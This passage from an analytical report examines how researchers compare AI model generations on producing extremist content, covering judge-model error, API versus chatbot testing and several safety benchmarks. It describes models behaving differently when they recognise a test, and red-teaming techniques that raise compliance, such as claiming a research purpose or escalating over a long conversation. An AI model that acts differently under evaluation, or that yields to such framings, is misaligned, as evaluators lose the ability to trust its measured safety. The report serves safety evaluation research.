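| Requests answered | 160 (80%) | 40 (20%) |
| Answers good enough to use | 30% | 90% |
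| Usable output | 48 | 36 |
| Usable output if the model refused nothing | 60 | 180 |

The newer model is three times as capable but produces a quarter less usable text. A researcher could judge it much safer by counting only refusals, or much more dangerous by reading only its answers. A small drop in its refusal rate, from 80 to 73 per cent, would mean it answered 54 requests instead of 40, which is enough for it to produce more usable text than the older model.

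The figure of 180 depends on the assumption that the newer model would have answered the 160 requests it refused much as it answered the other 40. That may be wrong, because the 40 were probably the mildest requests, and its answers to the rest might have been worse. Researchers can check this only with a version of the model that does not refuse, which outsiders rarely have for a closed model.

Some scoring systems combine willingness and quality in a single number. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested four companies' chatbots on six kinds of harm, including violent extremism. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 0 for any refusal and higher scores for more convincing and specific answers. This is a reasonable way to measure harm, but a low average could come from a model that writes poorly and always complies or from one that writes well and usually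 refuses. A comparison of generations therefore also needs separate scores for willingness and quality.

### Human raters and experts

People need to judge whether a text is "good enough to use", at least at first. The raters should not know which model wrote each text, and should read the texts in random order. The choice of raters depends on the question. Ordinary readers resemble the audience for propaganda, while specialists can tell whether a text uses a movement's coded language correctly.

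Even careful raters disagree about how to grade the same text. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had pairs of research assistants grade how chatbots responded to simulated users with delusions or conspiracy theories. The two graders' scores had a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 for the overall measures, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that more training might have helped, but some texts are ambiguous. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that on texts where language models disagreed about the right label, agreement between experts also fell, from 93 to 60 per cent. A comparison of two generations therefore needs at least two raters per text and a published rate of agreement between them.

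### How far can researchers trust judge models?

Human raters are slow, and reading extremist text can distress them. Most large studies now use judge models, which can score thousands of answers cheaply. Researchers often measure how well a judge agrees with people using Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

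A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Close to Human-Level Agreement* (2024) reported kappas of 0.54 and 0.62 between GPT-4 and human annotators on violent language in posts by incels, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. These scores are respectable but leave plenty of disagreement.

Nikolaev and Mattheis give more reason for caution. As described earlier, their expert found only 10 of 30 documents extremist after two models in turn had flagged them. The count also depended on which model was the judge. Given the same combined prompt and 200,000 documents, Qwen 2.5 flagged 986 and the newer Qwen 3.5 flagged 526. GPT-4o mini then upheld 274 of the first group and 241 of the second, so most of the difference came from documents that GPT-4o mini rejected.

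A hit rate of one in three on web documents does not carry over to tests of model output, because extremist texts are much rarer on the web than in those tests. Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of extremist texts and wrongly flags one harmless text in a thousand. Among 200,000 web documents, of which 70 are extremist, it will flag 63 correctly and about 200 wrongly. Among 200 model answers, of which half are extremist, the same error rates would produce almost no false alarms. In practice there would be more, because many of the harmless answers in such a test resemble extremist text, such as a summary of an extremist argument followed by a rebuttal.

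Agreement between several judge models is weak evidence that they are right. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared 12 models with experts at rating replies to hate speech. In one set of paired comparisons, even the model that agreed best with the experts, OLMo 2 32B, had a mean kappa of only 0.107 with them, compared with 0.390 with the other models. These figures do not transfer directly to recognising extremism, which is a different task, but judge models could share mistakes there too.

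For comparing generations, a judge that makes different mistakes on each model is worse than one that is equally unreliable on both. Chouldechova and colleagues show why with a formula:

expected measured rate = (*T* × true rate) + (*F* × (1 − true rate))

Here *T* is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *F* is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each model's answers correctly. The measured rates of harmful answers are nevertheless 46 and 60 per cent, a 14-point gap that comes entirely from the judge. Values that fit these figures are *T* = 0.76 and *F* = 0.16 for the first model, and *T* = 0.90 and *F* = 0.30 for the second.

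Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. The opposite error could occur with a model that always gives a warning before complying. If a judge treated the warning as a refusal, the model would look safer than it is.

Judge models can also favour their own output. Steel and colleagues chose judges from a company whose products they were not testing, whereas XGUARD used Llama 3 both as a model under test and as the detector. The best safeguard is for experts to score a random sample of each model's answers, so that researchers can report the judge's error rates separately for each model.

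### The product around the model

Afridi and colleagues argue that routing, tools, safety training and interface design have become part of the system that people use, which complicates comparisons between models. Besides filtering requests and answers, a chatbot service may add hidden instructions to a request for an extremist leaflet, send it to a smaller model or search the web. Testing the chatbot therefore means testing all these parts together.

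Steel and colleagues distinguish three layers of safety. The first is the model, with its safety training. The second is the developer's API, through which other software sends requests to the model. The API usually has few added safeguards. The third is the consumer app, which can have many more. Researchers mostly test through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate, but most people use the app.

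Testing a model through its API instead of its chatbot interface can change the results as much as moving to a new generation. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways. The API versions were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate. For ChatGPT, the gap between the API and the chatbot was about as large as the gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. Changing the API's settings and adding the chatbots' presumed hidden instructions did not reliably remove the difference. The tests covered general knowledge, reasoning, social bias and flattery, so they don't show how much the interface affects extremist output.

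It is hard to predict whether a model will behave worse through the API or in the chat interface. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o reinforced delusions and showed other harmful behaviours nearly twice as much through the API as in the chat interface, while GPT-5 showed slightly more of them in the chat interface. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o in both, but the improvement looked much larger through the API.

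Even a careful comparison between a chatbot's API and its app may not isolate the cause of a difference. Steel and colleagues drew harmful content from ChatGPT in 62 per cent of attempts through the API and 38 per cent in the app. But the app mostly ran a smaller model than the one they used through the API, and sometimes a more powerful one, so they could not tell whether the app's safeguards or its choice of model explained the difference.

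Researchers can reduce these problems by recording the exact model identifier, date, route (app or API), subscription, settings and available tools. Wang and colleagues also opened new accounts, turned off memory and, where possible, web search, and started every prompt in a fresh chat. They submitted each prompt by both routes within seconds and ran it five times. They still could not confirm that the app and the API used identical models, because developers do not disclose this.

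The test date matters because developers can change a model without changing its name. Kirgis and colleagues sent GPT-5 the same 14 opening prompts through the same API address in August and October 2025. In August, harmful behaviours were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as challenging a false belief. By October the ratio had reversed. A researcher who tested GPT-4o in August and GPT-5 in October could mistake the effect of an update for a difference between generations.

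### GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 120 prompts

A dispute in October 2025 involved several of these problems. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. Landymore reported in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 52 of them and GPT-5 to 63. The test did not cover extremism, but it is a useful example because two successive generations received identical prompts.

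The rates are 43.3 and 52.5 per cent, a difference of 9.2 points. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.433 × 0.567 ÷ 120 + 0.525 × 0.475 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.064

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12.6 points and a 95 per cent interval from about −3 to +22. The result is therefore compatible with GPT-5 being anything from slightly better than GPT-4o to much worse. CCDH would have needed about 460 prompts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one it observed.

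But both models received the same prompts, so the samples were not independent. A paired test accounts for this by counting only the prompts on which one model gave a harmful answer and the other did not. The totals show that GPT-5 alone failed on 11 more prompts than GPT-4o alone did, but they don't give either number. If GPT-5 alone failed on 11 and GPT-4o alone on none, the interval would run from about 4 to 14 points, which is good evidence that GPT-5 was worse. If the numbers were 40 and 29, it would run from about −4 to +23 points. Landymore describes several prompts that GPT-4o refused and GPT-5 answered, but the actual numbers can't be determined without the result for every prompt.

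CCDH also found that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-4o, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. That difference is much too large to be sampling error. GPT-5 also often put warnings right beside the harmful material, which is hedged compliance. OpenAI had trained it in "safe completion", giving as much help as is safe instead of refusing outright. CCDH claimed that this worked less well than the old refusals, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025).

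OpenAI replied that CCDH had tested GPT-5 through the API, not in ChatGPT, and that the study did not reflect improvements made in early October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document, gives the second point some support. It compares the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model and reports that, on difficult prompts about self-harm instructions, the share of answers that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 80.5 to 89.0 per cent. Those figures come from OpenAI's own tests and judge models, and they do not show that CCDH was wrong about the version it tested.

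The first point is weaker as a general defence because Kirgis and colleagues found, in their GPT-5 results, that the chat interface is not always safer. However, they studied delusions, not self-harm.

The October update also shows that results for one kind of harm do not carry over to another. The share of acceptable answers on extremism fell from 93.3 to 92.5 per cent, while most other categories improved. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts in each category, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this small decline was real or due to chance.

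Comparing scores from different documents is even riskier. The August model scored 0.876 on requests for personal data in the addendum, but 0.966 in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1, published in November 2025. Comparing the old model's score from the addendum with the new model's score from the system card would therefore mix changes in the test with changes in the model.

### Old prompts and models that recognise tests

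Fixed sets of prompts become less useful with time. By the release of GPT-5, OpenAI found that its recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard test of forbidden content, and that the test no longer usefully measured small changes in safety. Even if a model gives no harmful answers to 200 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 1.5 per cent. Small tests are especially unreliable for rare failures, a problem that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines.

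OpenAI replaced the test with a harder one, built around cases that its existing models had handled badly. It cautions that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary use. Choosing prompts this way can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. If researchers choose prompts because the old model failed on them once, some of those failures will have been bad luck, and the old model would do better on a second try. Researchers can limit this effect by running the old model again on the chosen prompts and by including prompts that they chose without looking at either model's answers.

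Developers also update tests as people find new ways to misuse models. Anthropic revised its tests on tracking and surveillance when it compared Claude Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6. Such a comparison is fair only if developers run both models on the revised test. A study that runs for several years can keep a core set of prompts fixed for continuity, then add new prompts in each round and run every model on them.

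Newer models may also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should consider it alongside evidence that the model recognises evaluations. Recognising tests could distort a comparison even when both models receive identical prompts. Suppose two generations would each give harmful answers to 20 per cent of real requests. The older model never recognises a test, while the newer one recognises half of the test prompts, whatever their subject, and refuses all of those. The measured rate would be 20 per cent for the older model but only 10 per cent for the newer one.

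Prompts that resemble real requests make a test harder for a model to recognise. Researchers can also look for mentions of testing in the reasoning that some models write before answering, and report the results with and without those cases. However, this would miss cases where a model recognised a test but didn't mention it in its reasoning.

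## What kinds of prompts are used, and how much do they matter?

A fair comparison gives two models the same prompts, but the result still depends on which prompts the researchers chose. A model may refuse to write a leaflet against newcomers, yet summarise an existing one and write a new one for a user who claims to be a teacher. In the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026, models complied with 17 per cent of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42 per cent of the same requests when the user claimed to be doing research.

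### Nine kinds of prompt

Most prompts in this field fall into nine kinds, which researchers often combine. The table gives an example of each for the hypothetical town.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral opening phrase | Half a sentence about the town's future, which the model finishes | What the model writes when nobody steers it |
| Factual question | A question about why the old families object to the newcomers | What the model knows, and whose account it gives |
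| Examples to imitate | Three of the old families' leaflets, with a request for a fourth | How well it picks up a style and a point of view |
| Named style or persona | A request to write as the old families' leader would | Whether it already knows the style, and whether playing a role changes what it will write |
| Specified format and audience | A request for a one-page leaflet for stallholders | Whether it can fit an argument to its readers |
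| Statement to agree or disagree with | A claim that the newcomers should never vote | The position it takes in its own voice |
| Document to summarise | One of the leaflets, with a request for a three-sentence summary | Whether it attributes hostile claims or repeats them as facts |
| Stated purpose | A request for a leaflet for a school lesson on prejudice | How far its willingness depends on the reason given |
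| Long conversation | Twenty messages from a stallholder who has lost trade | Whether its answers change as the exchange goes on |

A neutral opening phrase works well for testing a base model or a fine-tuned copy of one, such as the copies of GPT-2 that the Middlebury researchers tested. It reveals much less about a recent chatbot, which will probably finish the sentence blandly or ask what the user wants. Factual questions work on both kinds of model. Researchers can also build a prejudice into the question, as ADL did, and the model can then challenge the premise or answer as if it were true.

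Examples, personas and formats mostly test capability, but they test different skills. If the prompt includes three old leaflets, they already contain the old families' slang and complaints, so a model that writes a good fourth one may only be a good mimic. If the prompt only names the style, the model has to supply the slang itself. A persona can also affect disposition, because a model may write in character what it would not write in its own voice. Conspiracy Watch, which monitors conspiracy theories, took part in a two-day event where more than 45 experts tested AI systems for antisemitism. It reports striking differences depending on the language or persona in the prompt. Experts at such events usually improvise, so their results are better evidence that these differences exist than of how large they are.

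Statements to agree or disagree with are easy to score, but they are a poor guide to what a model will write on request. A model could disagree with the claim that the newcomers should never vote and still draft the leaflet if asked. When the prompt is a request to summarize extremist text, the user already has the text, so the model adds little to it. Moderators and researchers also have good reasons to want such summaries, so a refusal may be a fault. A summary is worrying when the model drops the attribution and writes that the newcomers are ruining the town, instead of writing that the leaflet accuses them of it.

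Researchers can add a stated purpose or a long conversation to any of the other kinds of prompt. Both additions mainly test the model's disposition, and both have become more important as models have changed.

### From fifty leaflets to one sentence

A user once had to retrain GPT-2 on fifty leaflets or show GPT-3 three, but one sentence describing the leaflet may now be enough. The user also needs less knowledge. Assembling a training set requires knowing where a movement publishes its texts, and picking three examples requires at least recognising typical ones, but a user who only describes the text may know little more than the movement's name. However, that user would also struggle to notice if the model got the slang wrong, and CREST considers slang the weak point of synthetic propaganda.

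A convincing leaflet is stronger evidence of a model's capability when the user supplied only a sentence than when the prompt included examples. A study that gives examples to an old model and only a description to a new one will therefore tend to understate the improvement.

Safety training gave users a reason to explain their requests. A base model continues the text of a prompt without deciding whether to help, so if the prompt mentions a school lesson, it may produce a lesson plan. A model with safety training has learned to help a teacher and refuse a propagandist, but both may ask for the same leaflet. The model can't check who is typing, and in a short exchange the stated reason may be its only evidence.

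GPT-3 treated a prompt without a stated reason simply as a request, but a recent model has to infer the purpose, and what it infers may change from one release to the next. Researchers can deal with this by sending each request several times with different reasons.

### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, tested 23 open-weight and four closed models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each response answered a single message, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. The testers framed each request in three ways: with an explicit intention to cause harm, with no particular purpose, and with a benign purpose such as research.

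Tech Against Terrorism's press release *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that the models fully refused 57 per cent of the time. Hedged compliance, the largest category other than refusal, made up 15 per cent. About a third of all responses gave usable help, meaning help beyond what a web search would easily turn up.

About 32 per cent of responses were usable, while 43 per cent were not full refusals, so roughly a quarter of the non-refusals gave no usable help. The 32 per cent depends partly on which models were in the sample. Two of the 27 were open-weight models whose safety training someone had deliberately removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If each model received the same number of prompts and all of those two models' compliant answers were usable, the rate for the other 25 would be about 27 per cent. That is still high, but it is a better estimate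 for models as their developers released them.

The most striking result is that compliance rose by 25 percentage points, from 17 per cent when the prompt stated a harmful purpose to 42 per cent when it stated a research purpose. Some press accounts made the effect look smaller. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that 32 per cent of queries produced usable information and that this "went up to 42%" when the testers presented the same question as research. These two figures are not comparable, because the 32 per cent measures usable help across all three framings, including research, whereas the 42 per cent measures compliance under the research framing alone.

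Chance is very unlikely to explain a 25-point gap. With about 830 responses per framing, the margin of error would be around four points if the responses were independent. The same models and requests recur, so the responses were not quite independent, but allowing for this would not make the gap disappear.

It is less clear what caused the gap. A claim to be doing research may have made the models more willing, or a declared wish to cause harm may have made them less so. The rate for the neutral framing would help to settle this, but the press release does not give it. We can estimate a minimum. If each framing made up a third of the prompts, and a response had to comply in order to be usable, then overall compliance was at least 32 per cent. The neutral rate was therefore at least 37 per cent:

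(17 + 37 + 42) ÷ 3 = 32

On these assumptions, users who gave no reason did almost as well as those who claimed to be researchers, or better. Most of the 25-point gap would then come from models refusing people who said they meant harm. This makes the 17 per cent a poor guide to real misuse, since few people planning an attack would say so.

The subject of the request seems to have mattered at least as much as the reason for it. Models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms. A model's average score therefore depends heavily on how many of a benchmark's prompts are about each subject.

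The results are less informative about individual models, because each of the 27 models gave only about 93 of the nearly 2,500 responses. The benchmark covered 26 kinds of misuse in three framings, so each model answered little more than one prompt per combination. For a model that gave usable help a third of the time, the margin of error would be about plus or minus ten points. Claude and Falcon3, a model from the United Arab Emirates, ranked safest, and two models from the French company Mistral ranked just above the two with no safety training. The order in the middle, however, could easily change in a second run.

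Adam Hadley, who presented the results, runs Tech Against Terrorism, which built the benchmark and paid for the work. The organisation also offers to help developers build its list of misuses into their own tests, so it has some interest in finding those tests inadequate. This is no reason to think the figures are wrong, but the release does not report how often graders agreed, and an independent repeat would be valuable.

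Tech Against Terrorism ran a larger version in the autumn. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five of more than 130 models failed it, and that some prompts began by stating that the user was a terrorist. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. That standard is reasonable for such a dangerous subject, but it produces very different numbers from an average across responses. A model that gives a complete answer to one mass-casualty prompt in 200, on average, has a 63 per cent chance of failing if it receives 200 such prompts. The autumn result therefore does not mean that models got worse after July, when about a third of responses were usable.

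### Propaganda and recruitment

Tech Against Terrorism's July release lists 151 ways in which terrorists could misuse AI, 26 of which were covered in the first run. The refusal rates it gives by subject all concern weapons, and it has no separate figure for propaganda or recruitment. The nearest result comes from the autumn run. Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, reports that a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with its safeguards removed gave specific help with promoting radical ideologies, financing terrorism and carrying out attacks. The standard version rejected dangerous prompts.

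*Generating Terror* (Weimann, Pack and colleagues, 2024) explores together how extremists might use language models for training, planning operations and propaganda. But these uses call for different tests, and there are two reasons not to apply the 17 and 42 per cent figures to propaganda.

Models refuse some subjects far more than others, and developers may have given propaganda more or less attention than knives in training. A stated purpose also matters differently for a leaflet than for a weapon. Instructions for making a bomb are equally dangerous whether a researcher or an attacker asked for them, but a leaflet with notes explaining its tricks may be useful in a classroom, and a novelist may need a believable demagogue. A model that writes the leaflet for a teacher and refuses it to a campaigner may be doing what its developer intended. Testers should therefore check whether the model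 adapts the text to the stated purpose, for example by adding the notes, or just produces the leaflet the campaigner wanted.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing propaganda in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. They asked recent models to persuade people on harmful topics, including radicalisation, without any technique to get round refusals. GPT and Claude models complied with almost none of the extreme requests, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all the persuasion requests in the test. Compliance with these direct requests varied far more between models than it did between stated purposes in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark.

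### A benchmark made of conversations

In the prompts described so far, the user knows what they want and asks for it. The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square, a Canadian non-profit, built a benchmark for a different situation, in which someone drawn to violent extremism talks to a chatbot. The foundation supports commitments governments and technology companies made after the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch.

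Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, explain that tests such as XGUARD examine the deliberate creation of extremist content, and that few studies look at long conversations. Their benchmark has three stages:

- Researchers write scenarios, which are messages that a person vulnerable to radicalisation might send. A panel checks them for realism, and some of its members work directly with people who are leaving violent extremism.
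- An AI system plays the user and holds a conversation with the chatbot.
- Judges score the conversation against a set of criteria. The team compares AI judges with human ones and treats the experts' scores as the standard.

In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Rice about the finished benchmark, now called Elevate, which the team ran on 11 chatbots. Rice distinguishes "exploration" scenarios, in which the user looks for information, from "expression" scenarios, in which the user airs a grievance. In the hypothetical town, a stallholder might ask how other places have kept newcomers out, or complain that the newcomers have ruined the business. The chatbot has to recognise a risk in the question and withhold some or all of the answer, and it has to respond to the complaint without making the stallholder's views more extreme.

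Researchers comparing two generations of models would need separate scores for exploration and expression, because a single score would be hard to interpret. A chatbot that refused to discuss anything political would do well on exploration and might also pass the expression test, while giving the stallholder no help.

A chatbot fails a scenario if a majority of judges fail it. The team did not require unanimity because people disagree about how much risk is acceptable at such an early stage. Rice says this disagreement appeared both in consultations and among the human judges. Majority voting gives a clear result, but a three-to-two decision counts the same as a unanimous one. If many unanimous failures became narrow ones with a new model, the failure rate would not change.

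Elevate measures how a chatbot responds to a person rather than how well it writes propaganda. It still bears on extremist content, because a chatbot can produce such content without being asked for it, which a test that only asks models for leaflets would miss. For example, if a stallholder complains about lost trade and the chatbot replies that the town can survive only by taking away newcomers' votes, the reply meets Berger's definition of extremism.

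### Why single messages may understate the problem

Tech Against Terrorism calls its July results a conservative floor, partly because each test consisted of one message. A real user can rephrase a refused request or work up to it in smaller steps. Each step may look harmless after the one before it, even if the model would have refused the final request if asked for it directly.

A model's earlier answers also stay in its context window, where they work rather like the examples in few-shot prompting. If the model agreed with the stallholder in its third reply, that reply becomes part of the prompt for the fourth. Many chatbots tend to agree with their users, which could make the effect stronger.

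*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a study from the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue, analysed about 1,800 responses from ten chatbots to prompts involving antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. On a scale from one to five, the average risk score of mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. Once a chatbot had adopted a way of responding, it often kept to it. Claude was the only one that consistently calmed conversations down.

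The rise is modest, an eighth of the scale's range, though a few conversations could have gone badly wrong without raising the average much. The cause could also be the later messages themselves rather than the length of the conversation, because a tenth message may be harder to answer well than a first. Researchers could test this by also sending the tenth message on its own in a new chat. If the answer was just as risky, the earlier exchange made no difference. Dukić and colleagues offer some evidence that harder messages are not the cause, because risk scores stayed broadly stable when the scenarios moved closer to harmful action.

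Conversation length also matters because a user reads more answers in a longer conversation. Dukić and colleagues classed one in 30 responses from mainstream chatbots as high-risk. If these occurred independently, a conversation of ten exchanges would have a 29 per cent chance of containing at least one. The true share of affected conversations is probably lower, because chatbots tend to keep to one way of responding. High-risk responses would then cluster in fewer conversations, with several in each.

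Some harm may not show up in any single answer. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes an example from the study in which the companion chatbot Nomi gradually gave way in a conversation about feminism and finally said it would no longer defend feminism. A judge who saw only that last statement would find nothing extremist in it. Dukić and colleagues found that even high-risk answers were more likely to support a conspiracy theory or grievance than to call for violence, and that many answers mixed corrections with validation.

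A long conversation can also make a model more cautious, because it gives the model more evidence of what the user intends. Gizmodo quotes a chatbot that refused to say where to buy knives, citing the user's earlier questions about revenge on bullies, school stabbings and the map of a particular school. In a single-message test, the question about knives would have looked like ordinary shopping, so such tests can overstate how much a model would help a harmful user in a longer conversation.

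Conversations are also harder to compare across model generations. If a simulated user reacts to each answer, two models receive the same first message but different ones after that. Researchers can send a fixed script instead, but its later messages may make no sense after an unexpected answer. They can also run many conversations from each scenario and compare the averages, which is expensive. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, or 1,120 exchanges, but these were split between two models and two interfaces, with only 14 conversations for each combination.

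### The prompt or the model?

Dukić and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's design affected risk more than the prompts did. Their main evidence is Gab.ai's chatbot Arya, which gave high-risk answers in 162 of 180 cases and accounted for the vast majority of all such answers. Changing the topic had no comparable effect. Among mainstream chatbots, companions, which simulate a friend or partner, were riskier than general-purpose ones.

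The conclusion holds for the systems and prompts in the study, but it depends on which ones were included. A sample that includes a chatbot as permissive as Arya will always show large differences between models. The study's prompts varied in ideology and in how close the user seemed to be to action, but other variations affected the results more in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. Two successive models from one developer are likely to be much more alike than Arya and Claude. When generations differ by only a few percentage points, changing a prompt's stated purpose or subject could easily have a larger effect, and could reverse which model looks safer.

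## Do newer models refuse more extremist requests?

Some do, but not consistently. In the clearest comparison, Meta's Llama 2 wrote extremist content for 58 per cent of a fixed set of prompts, while its successor, Llama 3, did so for 3 per cent. But GPT-5 refused fewer requests for antisemitic and dangerous material than GPT-4o, and OpenAI's own scores for extremism have gone both up and down since GPT-5.1. Refusals have also become a less useful measure, because OpenAI now trains its models to answer the safe part of a request instead of declining all of it.

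### From Llama 2 to Llama 3

The Llama result comes from XGUARD, the benchmark with the five-level severity scale. Abishethvarman and colleagues wrote one template that gives each request a research setting. They produced 3,840 prompts by filling in the blanks with every combination of four formats, five kinds of speaker, three subjects, four aims, two purposes and eight scenarios. One prompt might ask for a Facebook post in which a militant group spreads propaganda, and another for an article in which a politician tries to recruit supporters.

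The researchers gave the prompts to six open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They removed any closing discussion of risks from the responses, so a warning at the end did not count in a model's favour. Llama 3 then judged whether each response was extremist. The researchers also tried two ways of making the other five models safer. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

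| Model | As released | After extra fine-tuning | With safety examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 97.3 | 74.1 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 82.8 | 67.8 | 44.1 |
| Vicuna | 75.0 | 77.2 | 71.2 |
| Mistral | 71.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Llama 2 | 57.7 | 94.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3 | 3.2 | not reported | not reported |

As released, Llama 2 wrote extremist content for about 2,200 of the prompts and Llama 3 for about 120. Abishethvarman and colleagues attribute Llama 3's low rate to refusals.

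Bias in how Llama 3 classified its own output is unlikely to explain much of the gap. If Llama 3 had really written as much extremist content as Llama 2, and had detected all of Llama 2's, it must have missed 94 per cent of its own to produce this gap.

The single template is a bigger problem because the 3,840 prompts share most of their wording and cover only eight scenarios, so they are much less varied than their number suggests. If Llama 3's safety training had made it refuse that wording, it would have refused nearly all of the prompts, but it might still have complied with a request worded differently. The result shows that Llama 3 was far more resistant to this template, but it doesn't establish a general refusal rate for either model.

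XGUARD also provides little evidence about larger models or commercial chatbots. Even among small models, newer ones did not always refuse more requests. DeepSeek R1 came out after Llama 3 and still wrote extremist content for 83 per cent of the prompts.

The severity results need more caution than the yes-or-no results. Level 0 is a refusal, level 1 is ambiguous, level 2 expresses sympathy for extremist views, level 3 promotes or justifies violence, and level 4 recruits for or plans attacks. Abishethvarman and colleagues treat everything up to level 2 as speech that democracies normally protect. Gemma's and DeepSeek's responses were concentrated at levels 2 and 3, so some of the "successful attacks" on these models produced text in the protected range.

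The hypothetical leaflet against the newcomers would be hard to place on this scale. It never mentions violence, so a judge might put it at level 2, although it meets Berger's definition of extremism. The judge, Llama 3, was also poor at sorting the extremist texts into propaganda, recruitment, tactical learning and attack planning. It chose the right category for 28 to 51 per cent of each model's texts, while random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

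### Safety training that backfired

Extra safety training raised the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 from 57.7 to 94.5 per cent. The rate also rose slightly for Vicuna and Mistral, but fell for Gemma and DeepSeek.

The way Abishethvarman and colleagues built the training set probably explains this. They took responses to the XGUARD prompts, replaced those at levels 3 and 4 with a standard safety disclaimer, left those at lower levels unchanged, and trained each model on the mixture. Some of the unchanged responses were presumably at level 2, so the training may have taught Llama 2 to write sympathetic accounts of extremist views where it had previously refused.

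The prompts were little guide to whether a model should give a disclaimer or a full answer, because the researchers had chosen between the two based on the severity of an earlier response. Two nearly identical prompts could therefore have opposite correct answers. A model trained on such pairs may learn only that it should usually comply.

Putting four to six examples of safe behaviour in the prompt worked better for most models, lowering the rate for four of the five and nearly halving it for DeepSeek. But Llama 2's rate rose again, to 73.1 per cent. A developer can therefore add safety training to a new generation and end up with a model that refuses less, at least on some prompts.

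### Four pairs of models

Llama 2 and Llama 3 are small models from one developer, but *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared two models from each of four developers. The three researchers, who work at the training-data company Appen, had 26 specialists write 726 prompts meant to draw harmful answers. Half were text only, and the other half paired the same requests with an image. The researchers gave the prompts to the four older models and later to the four newer ones. Raters who did not know which model had written each answer gave 82,256 harmfulness ratings on a scale from one to five.

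Ford and colleagues report that attack success rates rose for GPT and Claude and fell for Mistral's Pixtral and Alibaba's Qwen. These are the percentages from their appendix.

| Older and newer model | All prompts | Text only | Text with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19 to 27 | 30 to 26 | 9 to 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 9 to 19 | 12 to 20 | 5 to 19 |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 62 to 55 | 63 to 60 | 61 to 50 |
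| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 39 to 34 | 31 to 33 | 47 to 35 |

The text-only column is the most relevant to extremist writing, and it differs from the totals. GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4o on text, and its overall decline came entirely from prompts with images. With 363 text-only prompts per model, the margin of error on each change is roughly five to seven points, and only Claude's eight-point rise is clearly larger than that.

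Even Claude's rise may come partly from differences between the raters. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, so a stricter second group would make every new model look worse. Ford and colleagues fitted a statistical model that adjusts for how strict each rater was and how much harm each prompt tended to produce. The odds of a higher harm rating on text-only prompts rose by about a quarter from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5, which is within the margin of error, and fell by about half from GPT-4o to GPT-5. These estimates are approximate because the fitting procedure did not fully converge, but they don't support the idea that the newer GPT and Claude models got worse at handling harmful text.

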